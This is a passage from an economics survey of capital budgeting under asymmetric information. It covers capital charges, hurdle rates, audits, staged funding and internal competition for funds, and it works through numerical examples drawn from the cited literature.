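For longer projects, the result depends on how the company spreads the cost over time. A project that costs 100 and brings in 57.62 at the end of each of two years has an NPV of zero at 10 percent. If the accountants write off 50 each year, residual income is −2.38 in the first year and +2.62 in the second, although the project earns exactly its cost of capital. A manager who might change jobs after a year would turn down a slightly better project because its residual income would still be negative in the first year. Writing off 47.62 in the first year and 52.38 in the second makes residual income zero in both. With this schedule, a good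 project adds to the manager's pay every year and a bad one reduces it, so even a manager who plans to leave early has reason to choose well.

Dutta and Reichelstein use a schedule of this type and ask what rate the company should charge. In their model, the manager has no particular liking for investment, and headquarters sets a hurdle rate above the cost of capital only to limit the manager's information rent. They show that headquarters can leave the investment decision to the manager if it sets the capital charge rate equal to that hurdle rate. With a hurdle rate of 25 percent, a line that costs 110 and brings in 132 earns a profit of 22 but bears a capital charge of 27.5, so the manager turns it down without being told to.

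In their model, the size of the manager's share of residual income does not affect which projects go ahead, because any positive share makes only projects above the hurdle rate attractive to the manager. Headquarters can therefore choose the share to motivate effort and the capital charge to control investment.

The two choices are no longer separate once the manager likes size for its own sake. Suppose the manager gets 5 percent of residual income and also values control of each 100 invested at 0.2. The cost of capital is 10 percent and projects last a year. A project that earns 8 percent reduces residual income by 2 per 100 invested, which costs the manager 0.1 in pay. The manager still invests, because the added size is worth 0.2. The lost pay outweighs the benefit of size only if the project earns less than 6 percent. To raise this cutoff to 10 percent, headquarters has to charge 14 percent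 for capital. The extra 4 points are the private benefit per 100 divided by the manager's share, 0.2/0.05. Headquarters would have to add 2 points if the manager's share were 10 percent, and 20 points if it were 1 percent.

When a company's capital charge exceeds its cost of capital, an outsider who knows only those two rates therefore cannot tell whether it is turning down good projects. In the example, a company with a 10 percent cost of capital charges 14 percent and funds exactly the projects that earn 10 percent or more, so it gives up no good projects. In Dutta and Reichelstein's setting, a company with the same two rates would turn down every project that earns between 10 and 14 percent. If both problems are present, the charge has to cover both. To enforce a cutoff of 13 percent on the empire builder in the example, headquarters would charge 17 percent.

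To set the extra charge, headquarters must know how much the manager values size. If some managers do not care about size, a charge of 14 percent makes them refuse good projects that earn between 10 and 14 percent. Arya, Baldenius and Glover propose a remedy that works if the empire builders also discount future pay more heavily than the company does, perhaps because they expect to move on. The company keeps the charge at its cost of capital and writes off more of the investment in the first year. This lowers residual income early and raises it later by an equivalent amount, which makes investing less attractive to the impatient empire builders without changing the choices of patient managers who do not care about size.

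Suppose the company discounts the two-year project at 10 percent and the manager at 20 percent. A manager who likes size half as much as in the previous example needs a first-year write-off of about 76 percent, up from 47.6 percent. With the full preference of 0.2 per 100, even writing off the entire cost in the first year would not quite be enough. The method also fails for an empire builder who has the same discount rate as the company, because shifting the cost between years then changes nothing.

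Competition between divisions can raise the charge further. Dutta and Reichelstein consider two divisions with one project each and a company that can fund only one of them. If the divisions have the same prospects beforehand, each reports its project's rate of return, and the higher report wins. Headquarters then charges the winner the loser's reported return or the ordinary hurdle rate, whichever is higher. Suppose the hurdle rate is 15 percent and the projects really earn 22 and 18 percent. With honest reports, the first division gets the money and pays 18 percent. If the second division claimed 25 percent, it would win but pay 22 percent for capital that earned 18. Neither manager can gain by lying, whatever the other reports. Competition also reduces the winner's information rent, because the charge would otherwise have been 15 percent.

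This works because a division's own report never affects its own charge. If the divisions differ, headquarters adjusts the comparison for how large a rent each manager could earn, and might not fund the project with the higher return. The scheme also assumes that managers do not care about size, so an empire builder could still gain by overbidding. The manager with the 18 percent project loses 0.2 in pay per 100 invested when charged 22 percent, exactly what controlling another 100 was worth to the manager in the earlier example.

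Risk aversion, by contrast, is a reason to lower the capital charge. A risk-averse manager who is paid a share of residual income dislikes projects with uncertain returns, and headquarters has to compensate the manager for bearing that risk. Dutta and Reichelstein find that the hurdle rate should rise to reflect this cost, but that the capital charge should be lower than the hurdle rate, because the manager's caution already rules out some risky projects and charging the full rate would rule out too many. A company can therefore have good reason to set the capital charge above its true cutoff if its managers want larger divisions, or below it if they fear risk.

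Capital charges have weaknesses that these models mostly leave out. If bonuses can't fall below zero, a manager who expects no bonus this year loses nothing by adding another bad project. The charge also does little to deter padded costs. In the report's first example, a manager who requests 110 for a line that needs 85 gains 25 in slack and reduces residual income by 27.5, including the charge on the extra capital. With a 5 percent share of residual income, the manager loses less than 1.4 in bonus. A fixed budget for the line would cap what either manager could get.

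The effect of residual-income pay on investment also depends on the pay measure it replaces. A manager paid on profit alone treats capital as free and invests too much, so adding a capital charge should reduce investment. A manager paid on the division's average return on investment may invest too little. If the division already earns 20 percent, a new project at 15 percent lowers the average, so the manager rejects it even though the company's capital costs only 10 percent. Switching that manager to residual income should increase investment. *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment* compares firms that switched from each kind of pay and finds opposite patterns of investment in the two groups, although the changes within each group are weaker and mixed. Residual income rose after firms adopted it as a pay measure. The opposite patterns are consistent with managers responding to the charge,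 but the evidence is too thin to show how large a charge headquarters needs.

### Why better pay does not end underinvestment

Even a well-designed pay contract does not generally make rationing unnecessary. In *Capital budgeting and compensation with asymmetric information and moral hazard* (2001) and, for companies with several divisions, *Capital Budgeting in Multidivision Firms* (2004), Bernardo, Cai and Luo let headquarters choose the manager's salary, performance pay and capital together. In their best contracts, a manager who reports a better project receives more performance pay and less salary. This discourages overstatement because a manager with a weak project would give up salary for a share of poor results. The company still generally invests less than it would if headquarters knew the quality of each project.

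Suppose, for example, that a project is equally likely to be mediocre, bringing in 1 for each unit of capital, or good, bringing in 1.5. Supplying k units of capital costs the company k²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. If headquarters knew the project's quality, it would supply 1 unit to a mediocre project and 1.5 to a good one. The manager must receive a fifth of what the project brings in to have a reason to work hard, and headquarters adjusts the manager's salary. Results also depend on effort and luck, so headquarters cannot infer the project's quality from them afterwards.

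Suppose headquarters sets the salary for reporting a mediocre project so that a manager who has one gets just enough to stay. A manager with a good project can call it mediocre and take the same salary and capital. The good project earns an extra 0.5 per unit of capital, and the manager keeps a fifth of that, a gain of 0.1 for every unit headquarters supplies to projects reported as mediocre. To get an honest report, headquarters has to pay that manager at least as much for telling the truth.

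Each unit of capital for a mediocre project therefore raises what the company must pay the managers of good ones. Headquarters does best by cutting the mediocre project from 1 unit to 0.9. The good project keeps its full 1.5, and its manager earns 0.09 more than the minimum needed to stay. If four projects in five were good, more managers would earn this extra pay, so headquarters would cut the mediocre projects to 0.6.

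The salaries in the example follow the pattern in the contracts. When half of projects are good, a manager who reports a good project receives 0.18 less salary than one who reports a mediocre project, but can expect 0.45 in performance pay instead of 0.18. A manager who claimed a mediocre project was good would collect only 0.3 in performance pay and end up 0.06 worse off, so the contract stops exaggeration. The underinvestment comes from the cost of stopping the opposite lie, in which a manager reports a good project as mediocre to get easier terms. The same trade-off between rent and investment raises the hurdle rate when managers pad costs.

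Mon reports in *Capital Budgeting Under Asymmetric Information and Product Market Competition* that the lowest-quality projects in the 2001 model receive no capital. Other models of empire building allocate more to weak projects. Weiskirchner-Merten (2023), in *Capital budgeting and managerial empire building*, finds that headquarters should underinvest when expected profitability is high and overinvest when it is low. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, reach a similar conclusion about the productivity of capital in a model where headquarters can also audit.

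Overfunding weak projects gives empire builders some of what they want, but it probably also reduces what headquarters must pay them to report honestly. A manager with a weak project is tempted to call it strong because strong projects get more capital. If strong projects get 100 and weak ones 60, the temptation is the pleasure of controlling another 40. Giving them 95 and 65 reduces the difference to 30 and saves a quarter of the payment. Small departures from the ideal sizes cost the company very little, so some narrowing is worthwhile. Whether weak projects should get too much or too little depends on which lie is more expensive to prevent. Managers who enjoy size regardless of quality are tempted to overstate, while those who profit from an easy target are tempted to understate.

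All of these contracts assume that the manager stays if the terms match some fixed alternative. In Mon's model, the manager can take the project to a venture capitalist, as Xerox employees did when headquarters refused to fund their ideas. Some founded Adobe and 3Com. Even when headquarters knows how good the project is, a strong enough outside offer changes how much capital headquarters should supply. A manager who enjoys running a large project will accept capital in place of pay, so headquarters first matches the offer by funding the project beyond its most profitable size. It raises pay only when further overfunding would cost more than cash, and if the offer is higher still, it lets the manager leave.

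## Audits, staged funding and keeping to an announced limit

Most of the rules described so far rely on what the manager reports, on charges for capital, or on limits set in advance. Headquarters can also examine a project itself before funding it. Such an audit takes time and skilled staff, so headquarters wants to save it for requests where a wrong decision would cost more than the audit.

### A limit that the division can ask to exceed

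In *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information*, Harris and Raviv (1996) worked out how to ration audits when a company has one project to fund. Headquarters gives the division an initial spending limit. The manager can ask for more, but then risks an audit.

Suppose the best size for a project lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every size equally likely, and only the manager knows which is best. The manager wants as much money as possible, whatever the best size is. If headquarters grants the wrong amount, it loses the square of the error divided by 100, so an error of 20 costs 4. An audit also costs 4 and reveals the best size. If an audit shows that the manager exaggerated, the manager gets nothing.

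Without audits, headquarters can only give everyone the same amount, as it does with padded costs. The best amount is 50, which gives an average loss of 8.33. If headquarters audits everyone, it always grants the right amount but pays 4 per audit.

Headquarters does better by giving 20 without question to any manager who asks and auditing every manager who claims to need more than 40. If the audit confirms the claim, the project gets its full amount. The cutoff is 40 because giving only 20 to a project that needs 40 costs headquarters 4, the same as an audit.

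However, headquarters does not have to audit every large request. It only has to audit often enough that a manager who needs 15 gains nothing on average by asking for 50. In the best plan of this kind, headquarters gives 23.4 freely and starts auditing at requests of about 31. It audits 49 percent of requests for 50. The project gets 50 if an audit confirms the need and 45.8 if there is no audit. A manager who lies therefore has a 51 percent chance of getting 45.8, which averages 23.4, the same amount available without lying. A false request for 100 brings more money if it isn't audited, so headquarters has to audit 76 percent of requests for that amount.

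| Rule | Given freely | Share of divisions audited | Average cost to headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 50 | 0% | 8.33 |
| Audit everyone | none | 100% | 4.00 |
| Audit every request above 40 | 20 | 60% | 2.93 |
| Audit larger requests by chance | 23.4 | 39% | 2.06 |

The last rule is more generous than the one above it because a manager who can have 23.4 for certain is less tempted to gamble than one who can have 20, so fewer audits are needed.

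Projects that need less than 23.4 get too much under this plan. Those that need a little more get too little, and so do larger ones that are not audited. Harris and Raviv report the same pattern in their model, with overinvestment when capital is unproductive and underinvestment when it is productive. Giving the weak projects less would tempt their managers to exaggerate, and the extra audits needed to stop that would cost more than the overfunding.

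Headquarters could instead pay the managers of weak projects to accept less funding. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko 2018) allows for this in a one-project benchmark for a longer model. Suppose a manager values each dollar of investment as much as 25 cents of pay. All unaudited reports must be worth the same to the manager, who would otherwise never make the less attractive ones. If each must be worth 5 in pay, headquarters can grant 20 with no bonus, or grant 12 with a bonus of 2.

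A dollar of investment then costs headquarters only 75 cents, because it saves 25 cents of bonus. Headquarters keeps investing in a weak project until the last dollar brings in 75 cents, so it still invests more than the NPV rule allows. A strong project cannot get more than 20 without an audit, because the manager would have to pay headquarters for the excess and has no money to do so.

Audits also work less well if headquarters cannot punish a liar severely. Suppose a manager caught lying in a request for 50 still receives 10. If the limit and the grants stay the same, headquarters has to audit 63 percent of requests for 50 to deter lying, up from 49 percent. Patel and Urgun (2021), in *Costly Inspection and Money Burning in Internal Capital Markets*, combine inspection with bureaucracy, which wastes managers' time but can help allocate capital, much like the paperwork in Ambrus and Egorov's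 model.

### One budget for several projects

A division usually has more than one project, which lets headquarters use the manager's knowledge at lower cost. Harris and Raviv (1998) extend their model to two projects in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*. Headquarters sets a single initial limit for both and lets the manager divide the money. The manager can again ask for more, at the risk of an audit.

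If headquarters gives 50 to each of two projects like the one above, without audits, the average combined loss is 16.7. If it instead gives the division 100 for both, the manager can move money to where it is needed, and the average combined loss falls by half, to 8.33. For example, with needs of 30 and 90, the manager would spend 20 on the first project and 80 on the second, so each would fall short by 10.

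This works because the manager wants a larger total but has no reason to divide it badly. Harris and Raviv assume that the manager's preferences are similar, but not identical, to those of headquarters. A manager with a pet project would divide the 100 less well. Harris and Raviv find that headquarters delegates more when investigations cost more, since delegating can avoid that expense.

The projects may also come up one after the other. In a version of Harris and Raviv's model without audits, headquarters responds to high spending on the first project by allowing less for the second. In the example, the division gets 100 for both but has to decide how much to spend on the first before it knows what the second will need. If the first needs 80, the division does best to spend 65 and keep 35. The average loss for the pair is 12.5, which is larger than when the manager knows both needs at once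 but smaller than with two separate grants of 50.

Suppose headquarters can audit the first project at a cost of 4. Without an audit, a first project that needs 80 is short by 15, and the second is expected to be short by 15 as well. Each shortfall costs 2.25. Their total of 4.5 exceeds the cost of the audit, so headquarters should audit, grant the full 80 itself and leave 50 for the second project. If the first project needed 70, the two losses would total only 2, and headquarters should leave the division to manage with its 100. With these numbers, an audit is worthwhile if the first project needs more than about 78.

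Malenko extends this reasoning to a company in which projects keep arriving at random times. Headquarters opens a spending account for the division and adds to it over time. The manager can spend the balance on any project without asking. For a project above a certain size, the manager can ask headquarters to audit it. If the manager's claim is true, headquarters pays for the whole project and leaves the account balance unchanged. If the claim is false, headquarters empties the account.

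The account makes the manager bear the consequences of spending, since money spent today is not available for the next project. To keep the manager from rushing, headquarters has to increase the balance at the manager's discount rate. At 12 percent, the rate in Malenko's numerical example, 100 left in the account becomes 112 a year later, which is worth the same to the manager as 100 now. The manager therefore gains nothing by spending early on a poor project and might as well wait for a good one.

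Headquarters adds less to the account if it also expects to pay for large projects, because the manager enjoys running those too. If the large projects are likely to bring the division 5 a year, the account grows by 7. Once the balance reaches a ceiling, headquarters stops adding to it and pays the manager cash instead.

When headquarters audits a project, it already knows that the manager is not exaggerating, so charging the project to the account would only leave the division short of money for later projects. For the same reason, headquarters should audit a large enough project even when the account could cover the cost, rather than wait until the division has run out of money.

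Cheaper audits lower the project size at which headquarters steps in. In the two-project example, cutting the cost of an audit from 4 to 1 lowers the threshold from about 78 to about 64. Malenko proves this effect for a single project, provided the manager's guaranteed payoff stays the same. There is no proof for the full model, but every numerical case Malenko tried gave the same result. When audits are cheaper, headquarters also adds to the account more slowly, because it funds more projects directly.

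*Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011), an earlier version of this work, describes the two extremes. If audits are too expensive to use, the manager can spend a fixed account freely. If audits cost nothing, all spending needs headquarters' approval. The paper mentions a textile plant in India whose manager needed the division manager's approval for even minor spending. The division manager lived in the building next door, which probably made checking very easy.

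This system depends on several assumptions. Each dollar of investment must give the manager the same private benefit in every project. If managers enjoy renovating their offices more than paying for marketing, a single account will lead them to spend too much on renovations. The 2011 version suggests separate accounts for different kinds of spending. New projects must also be unrelated to old ones, and the division must accept or reject each one immediately. Finally, the system assumes that audits are perfect and that headquarters can commit to following the rules indefinitely.

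Malenko's basic model also assumes that headquarters never learns how a project turned out, which rules out performance pay. If headquarters can sometimes see a success, it should add to the division's account when it sees one and reduce the balance when it doesn't. If it has both a cheap but unreliable audit and an expensive one, it should use the cheap one for medium-sized projects. When the cheap audit is inconclusive, the division may have to pay part of the cost from its own account, which discourages the manager from exaggerating even when the audit might miss it.

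Many companies cancel whatever a division has not spent by the end of the year, which encourages a rush to spend. This rule is not optimal in Malenko's model, where the division keeps its unspent balance. But Malenko thinks cancelling the money is a natural choice for a headquarters that does not know how much its managers enjoy spending.

### Hurdle rates that change with the division's record

A spending account implies a hurdle rate for the last dollar spent on a project, and that rate changes from month to month. A manager who is nearly out of money should put less into a decent project to save some for a better one. In Malenko's model, every project gets some money, but a division with a low balance invests less than the NPV rule calls for, and one with a high balance invests more. Two divisions can therefore spend very different amounts on the same proposal because one has had more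 projects lately.

How much a project receives also depends on who pays for it. In the two-project example, a first project that needs 78.3 gets about 64 if the division pays and the full 78.3 if headquarters does. Malenko similarly predicts that, in companies, headquarters will invest more than a division would in a project of the same quality. Another prediction is that heavy spending from the account lowers later investment, whereas a large project that headquarters pays for does not. Researchers could test this if they knew which projects each side had funded.

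Headquarters can also change the hurdle rate openly. *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Hidden Volatility* (Feng and Westerfield, 2017) studies a manager who can put part of the capital into projects that are enjoyable but earn nothing. Headquarters watches the division's cash flow continuously, so it can tell how much the cash flow varies but not why. A manager who diverts capital can hide the diversion by making the remaining investments riskier.

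Suppose the variability of the cash flow is proportional to the riskiness of the projects times the square root of the capital invested in them. If a manager receives 100 but invests only 81, the square root falls from 10 to 9. Choosing projects that are about 11 percent riskier restores the original variability, so headquarters sees nothing unusual.

Headquarters responds by offering the manager a choice of terms. In Feng and Westerfield's illustration, the manager can receive 10 percent of the cash flow left after paying for capital and be charged 7 percent for that capital, or receive 15 percent and be charged 8 percent. The manager then decides how much capital to take and how much risk to run. A larger share makes diverting capital less attractive, because the manager loses more of the income the capital would have earned.

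Headquarters revises these terms as results come in. After a run of bad results, the manager's prospects may fall so low that the two sides have to part, which leaves both worse off. Headquarters therefore wants those prospects to vary less at such times. Depending on the kind of project, it does this with a larger share, which makes the manager too cautious, or a smaller one, which leads the manager to take too much risk. The division often uses less capital than would be best with full information, and never more.

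Feng and Westerfield's hurdle rate is also a capital charge, so it restrains managers who inflate forecasts.

### Funding a project in stages

Headquarters often commits only part of the money at first. A company may pay for a prototype before deciding on a factory, or for an early drug trial before a larger one. Baiman and colleagues study how staging the funding changes the problem of slack. Managers can enjoy some kinds of slack, such as a better laboratory or extra staff, only while the project lasts. If headquarters stops the project after the first stage, the manager loses the benefit and headquarters does not get its money back.

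In their model, the manager knows what the research stage will cost and headquarters does not. Once the research is complete, both learn what the project will gain or lose if it continues. Headquarters announces at the start how it will use that information to decide whether to continue, and it can make the decision depend on the research cost the manager reported.

Suppose the research costs 10, 20 or 30, with equal probability. Continuing the project afterward will produce anything from a loss of 160 to a gain of 160, with every value equally likely. If headquarters continues only when the project will make a gain, it continues half the time and gains 80 on average when it does. The research is therefore worth 40 before its cost is deducted, so it is worth funding even at a cost of 30.

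If headquarters treats the research budget as a one-period problem, it sets a limit of 20 and refuses the project that costs 30. It keeps 20 in each of the other two cases, an average of 13.3 across all three. With a limit of 30 it would keep only 10, because every manager would ask for 30. The first stage here involves ordinary capital rationing, as Baiman and colleagues also find.

But headquarters can improve on this with its decision at the second stage. A manager whose research costs 10 could report 20 and have 10 left over, but benefits from the extra 10 only if the project continues. Headquarters can therefore discourage the lie by stopping more projects after a report of 20 and continuing more after a report of 10.

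In the best plan, headquarters continues after a report of 20 only if the project will gain at least 18.3, so it drops some worthwhile projects. After a report of 10, it continues unless the project will lose more than 14.8, which means it knowingly continues some projects that will lose money.

A manager who lies now has a 44 percent chance of enjoying slack of 10, which is worth 4.4. An honest manager has a 55 percent chance of enjoying the slack headquarters provides, so slack of 8.1 is enough to make honesty as attractive as lying. Headquarters can therefore give that division 18.1 instead of the 20 it would otherwise have had to give. After allowing for the bad decisions at the second stage, headquarters keeps 13.7 on average, up from 13.3. It still refuses the project that costs 30.

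The gain in this example is small, and part of the plan depends on the manager having a fixed salary. A bonus of 4.4 for reporting a low cost would be worth as much to the manager as 8.1 of slack, which the manager often does not get to enjoy. If headquarters could pay that bonus, it would have no reason to continue projects that lose money, though it would still drop some good ones.

In Baiman and colleagues' model, a company persists with a failing project because headquarters promised to, and that promise made the manager's first budget request smaller. They contrast this with the view that the person in charge carries on to protect a reputation, since stopping would mean admitting poor judgment. An outsider who saw only the second stage would probably have trouble telling the two explanations apart.

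In Antle and Fellingham's 1990 model, as Baiman and colleagues describe it, the manager sees a new and independent project each period, reports on it, and can consume any slack immediately. Headquarters can still use the later project to encourage honesty about the earlier one.

In the earlier example, where costs range from 80 to 120 and a project is worth 110, each project on its own gets a limit of 95. A manager whose first project costs 90 keeps 5 and can expect slack of about 2.8 from the next one. Headquarters could instead offer that manager 90 now and a limit of 105 next time. The manager's expected slack from the second project would rise to 7.8, which exactly offsets the lost 5.

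Headquarters saves 5 on the first project and expects to keep 3.1 on the second, down from 5.6, so it comes out 2.5 ahead. The manager is no worse off, because the higher limit that provides slack also allows more investment. With a limit of 105, headquarters funds good projects that it would have refused at 95, so less of the total is wasted. A manager whose first project really costs 95 cannot carry it out with 90, and so gets 95 both times.

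### Keeping to the announced rule

Each of these arrangements requires headquarters to do something later that it will not want to do. Once the division has accepted 90 for the first project, headquarters would rather set the next limit at 95 than at 105. In the two-stage model, it would rather stop a project that will lose 14, and continue one that will gain 15 even if the manager reported a high research cost.

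A promise to refuse a project is harder for headquarters to keep than a promise of a higher limit. If headquarters goes back on a higher limit, the manager will protest, and other managers will hear about it. If it relents and funds a good project that it had promised to refuse, nobody protests, because the division gets its money and headquarters gets a profitable project.

Managers who expect headquarters to relent will hold out for a second offer, as with the earlier limit of 95, but they also lose by waiting. Suppose headquarters makes an offer on the earlier single project worth 110 and can make one more a year later if the division refuses. Waiting a year reduces the value of everything by 10 percent for both sides. If headquarters could commit to a single offer, it would choose 95 and keep 5.6 on average.

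If headquarters cannot keep to its limit, its best first offer is about 96, and only managers with costs below about 84.6 accept, because the others know that a better offer is coming. A year later headquarters offers 97.3, its best offer given the costs that remain. A manager whose project costs 90 would have accepted 95 under a firm limit but now waits a year for 97.3. Headquarters keeps 5.2 on average. It funds slightly more expensive projects than it would under a firm limit, but it pays more for the cheap ones, and many of them start late.

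If headquarters can make just one more offer after the first is refused, it loses only about 7 percent of what it would have kept, but it would lose more if it could keep making offers. As the time between offers shrinks, the first offer has to approach 110, and headquarters keeps almost nothing. Ronald Coase made the same argument in 1972 about a monopolist who cannot promise customers that the price will not fall.

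Headquarters also has difficulty committing to audits. If the chance of an audit is high enough to deter lying, every request is honest and audits find nothing wrong, so headquarters will be tempted to save money by stopping them. Once managers notice, they have reason to exaggerate again. Malenko's 2011 version lets the two sides renegotiate the spending account but still assumes that headquarters keeps its promises about audits.

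In that version, headquarters still uses an account and a size threshold, but the account is smaller. An almost empty account is meant to penalize the division for spending too much. It also makes the division invest too little in good projects, so headquarters would gain by adding money to the account. A manager who expects headquarters to do so has less reason to spend carefully.

A company can make its investment limit more credible by making the limit costly to exceed. Zhang, in *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment*, compares the NPV rule with a high hurdle rate and with a fixed budget. Both of the stricter rules fail if the company later expands its investment, but a fixed budget is harder to expand. Headquarters can waive an announced hurdle rate whenever it sees a project it likes. If it has already allocated a fixed budget, it must raise more capital to fund another project, which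 is costly. Zhang offers this as a reason why some companies choose to ration capital.

The same reasoning applies to padded requests. Suppose a company has offered many divisions 95 each, and some have refused. If their refusals are honest, the best second offer is 102.5. Three in ten of those divisions would accept, and headquarters would keep 7.5 on each, for an expected gain of 2.25 per refusal. With 40 refusals, that comes to 90. If arranging new finance has a fixed cost of 100, the company will keep to its original budget, and managers who know this have no reason to hold out for a second offer.

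With 100 refusals, the expected gain is 225 and the company would raise the money. A fixed budget is therefore less convincing when a company turns down many projects, because the company can spread the cost of new finance across them. The budget is also unconvincing if the company has spare cash, since headquarters can then increase it as easily as it could waive a hurdle rate.

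## How tight limits change project search and lobbying

In the examples so far, the division already has a project, and headquarters only has to decide how to fund it. But someone in the division first had to notice the opportunity, design the project and look for ways to make it cheaper, usually before headquarters heard about it. A limit on funding affects how much of this work a manager is willing to do.

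### When the manager's work improves the project

Suppose the manager of the project that is worth 110, costs between 80 and 120, and has a limit of 95 can redesign it before making a request. The redesign lowers every possible cost by 10, but it takes effort that the manager values at 6, and headquarters cannot see whether it has happened. Under the limit of 95, the redesign raises the manager's expected slack from 2.8 to 7.8. Because this gain of 5 is less than 6, the manager submits the original design, and headquarters' expected gain is 5.6.

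A limit of 99 would raise the gain to 6, just enough to make the redesign worthwhile. Headquarters would keep 11 on each funded project instead of at least 15, but it would fund nearly three-quarters of projects instead of three-eighths, so it would keep an average of 8 across all projects. If headquarters could see the redesign and refuse money to managers who had skipped it, a limit of about 92 would be enough, and it would keep 9.9 on average.

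Dutta and Fan (2009), in *Hurdle Rates and Project Development Efforts*, also find that the best hurdle rate is always lower when headquarters cannot observe the work that goes into developing a project than when it can. The rate can even be lower than the cost of capital.

Dutta and Fan's later paper on innovation shows how the best hurdle rate can fall below the cost of capital. If headquarters can commit to a hurdle rate in advance, the best premium over the cost of capital equals the usual adjustment for information rent minus what the manager's effort adds to the project's expected return. If the adjustment is 5 points and effort adds 8, the hurdle is 3 points below the cost of capital. Headquarters then knowingly funds some projects that lose money, because the better chance of approval encourages managers to develop good ones.

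The 2009 paper also finds that hurdle rates should be lower in companies with middling investment opportunities than in companies with very good or very poor ones. This is probably because a small change in the hurdle rarely affects whether an excellent or hopeless project is approved, so it has little effect on how hard the managers of those projects work.

A generous limit encourages effort only if managers expect headquarters to keep it. Once the manager has redesigned the project, headquarters would do best to cut the limit to 90, because headquarters would then keep 10 instead of 8. A manager who expects this cut won't redesign the project. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side invests first and the other then sets terms without taking that investment into account.

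In Dutta and Fan's later paper, a headquarters that approves each project itself cannot commit to a low hurdle. It raises the hurdle when it expects better projects, so the divisions that depend most on innovation face the highest hurdles. An unusually high hurdle in a research-heavy division may therefore reflect this inability to commit.

Better audits can leave headquarters worse off. If the redesign costs the manager only 3, the manager will do it even when expecting a limit of 90, because it adds 3.75 to expected slack. Headquarters then keeps 10. If headquarters can also run a free investigation that succeeds half the time, the manager gets slack only when the investigation fails. The redesign then adds at most 2.5 to expected slack, so the manager skips it, and headquarters keeps only about 8.4. Dutta and Fan prove that this happens in their model whenever the manager's effort has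 a large enough effect on returns.

Dutta and Fan's remedy is for headquarters to let the manager decide, pay the manager on residual income, and fix the capital charge in advance at a lower rate than it would choose later. This always produces more effort than central approval. However, headquarters gives up the chance to stop bad projects that an investigation would have caught, so the arrangement is best for large projects and for divisions that depend on innovation. Harris and Raviv would keep large projects under central control, because in their model managers want bigger divisions and the supply of projects is fixed. Dutta and Fan support their result by citing data from Italian manufacturers in which delegating decisions increased informal investment in research and development.

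Slack encourages a manager to search for a better project only if finding one gives the manager more slack. A manager who gets 10 of slack whatever the project costs has no more reason to look for a cheaper one than a manager who gets none. Arya and colleagues make this distinction and say the traditional debate missed it by focusing only on the amount of slack.

They then ask how an accounting system could protect the reward when headquarters makes no promises. Consider a project that is worth 130 and costs 80, 100 or 120. The chances of these costs are 30, 10 and 60 percent without a search, and 60, 20 and 20 percent after a search that costs the manager 5. If the accounts show the exact cost, the manager gets no slack and so does not search. Headquarters then keeps 24 on average.

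Suppose instead that the accounts show only whether the project cost 120 or less than 120. If headquarters learns this before the division builds, it offers only 80 for projects below 120, since three in four of them cost 80. The manager again has no slack and does not search, and headquarters keeps 21. But if headquarters gets the figures only after the division has built the line, it has to pay 100 for any cost below 120, because the project may have cost that much. A manager who finds an 80 project then keeps 20. Searching now adds 6 to the manager's expected slack, which is worth the effort, and headquarters keeps 26. The figures would not have helped if they had been late but exact, or early but vague. Arya and colleagues observe that accounting information is often both late and vague, and that this may sometimes be useful.

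### When the manager's work reveals what the project is worth

*Positive hurdle rates without asymmetric information* (Chen and Jiang, 2004) models a manager who benefits from part of an investment's profits and can collect information about the project, but never knows more about it than the company does. The company still commits to a hurdle above zero because a higher hurdle gives the manager more reason to collect information.

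For example, suppose the cost of capital is zero and a project costs 100 and brings in either 130 or 80, with equal odds. The manager receives 10 percent of any profit and bears 10 percent of any loss. The manager can spend 1 on an investigation, which has an 80 percent chance of showing both the manager and headquarters whether the project will bring in 130 or 80.

If the company funds anything with an expected profit, the project goes ahead without an investigation because it earns 5 percent on average. The manager can expect 0.5 from it. An investigation would raise this to 1.3 by catching most of the bad projects, but the gain of 0.8 is less than the cost of 1. With a hurdle rate of 10 percent, an uninvestigated project is rejected. The manager then gets nothing without an investigation and 1.2 with one, so the manager investigates. The average profit rises from 5 to 12.

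The drawback is that when the investigation fails, the company has to refuse a project worth 5 on average, although both sides know it should go ahead. Chen and Jiang's best hurdle balances the value of better information against the loss of profitable projects.

The two results differ because they make different assumptions about what the manager's effort does. In Dutta and Fan's model, effort raises the project's return and the manager is rewarded for returns above the hurdle, so a higher hurdle reduces the reward for effort. In Chen and Jiang's model, effort reveals whether the project is good but does not change it, and the hurdle stops the manager from going ahead without that information. Paying this manager as Dutta and Fan describe would not reverse the result, since information would still become more valuable as the hurdle rose towards the project's average return.

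Even in Chen and Jiang's setting, a hurdle can be too high. At 35 percent, no project in the example could pass, so the manager would have no reason to investigate any. A moderately high hurdle therefore seems most useful where ideas are plentiful and managers propose them without much checking. It is more likely to do harm where good ideas take a lot of work to produce.

A high hurdle can also help a company bargain for better terms with outsiders. Barry, Carlin and colleagues show in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* that these terms can be worth more than the projects the company forgoes, even if it set the hurdle for another reason.

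### Competing for a fixed pool

A division that shares a fixed pool of money with others has to outperform them, whatever the official hurdle rate is. In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, Stein (1997) calls headquarters' role in this competition "winner-picking". Headquarters can move money from one division to a more promising one, which a bank cannot do with its borrowers. It can therefore create value even if it cannot raise more money than the divisions could have raised separately. Stein's model implies that this sometimes works better with a small, focused set of projects, perhaps because similar projects are easier to compare.

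If two projects each have an NPV between 0 and 30, with every value equally likely, choosing one at random gains an average of 15, choosing the better one gains 20, and funding both gains 30. Winner-picking is a good way to use scarce money, but it is not a reason to fund only one project when the company has enough money for both.

The reason for a tight limit has to come from its effect on managers. Inderst, Mueller and Münnich find that an investor with "shallow pockets" can improve the incentives of the entrepreneurs it finances, because a positive NPV is no longer enough to get a project more money. Suppose two managers each have a project worth 5 and can raise its value to 15 with effort that costs them 2. Each manager gets a benefit of 6 if their project is funded. If the company has enough money for both projects, neither manager makes the effort, and the company gains 10. If it has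 money for only one, both managers make the effort to compete for the funding, and the company gains 15 from the project it funds.

This depends on the managers being evenly matched. If the first project is already worth 20, the second manager cannot win and the first cannot lose, so neither makes an effort. The company gets 20, whereas funding both projects would have brought in 25. *Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* (Inderst and Laux, 2005) finds that competition for funds is certain to help only if the divisions have the same financial resources and investment potential. Otherwise it can lower the company's value, even when headquarters always gives the money to the best project.

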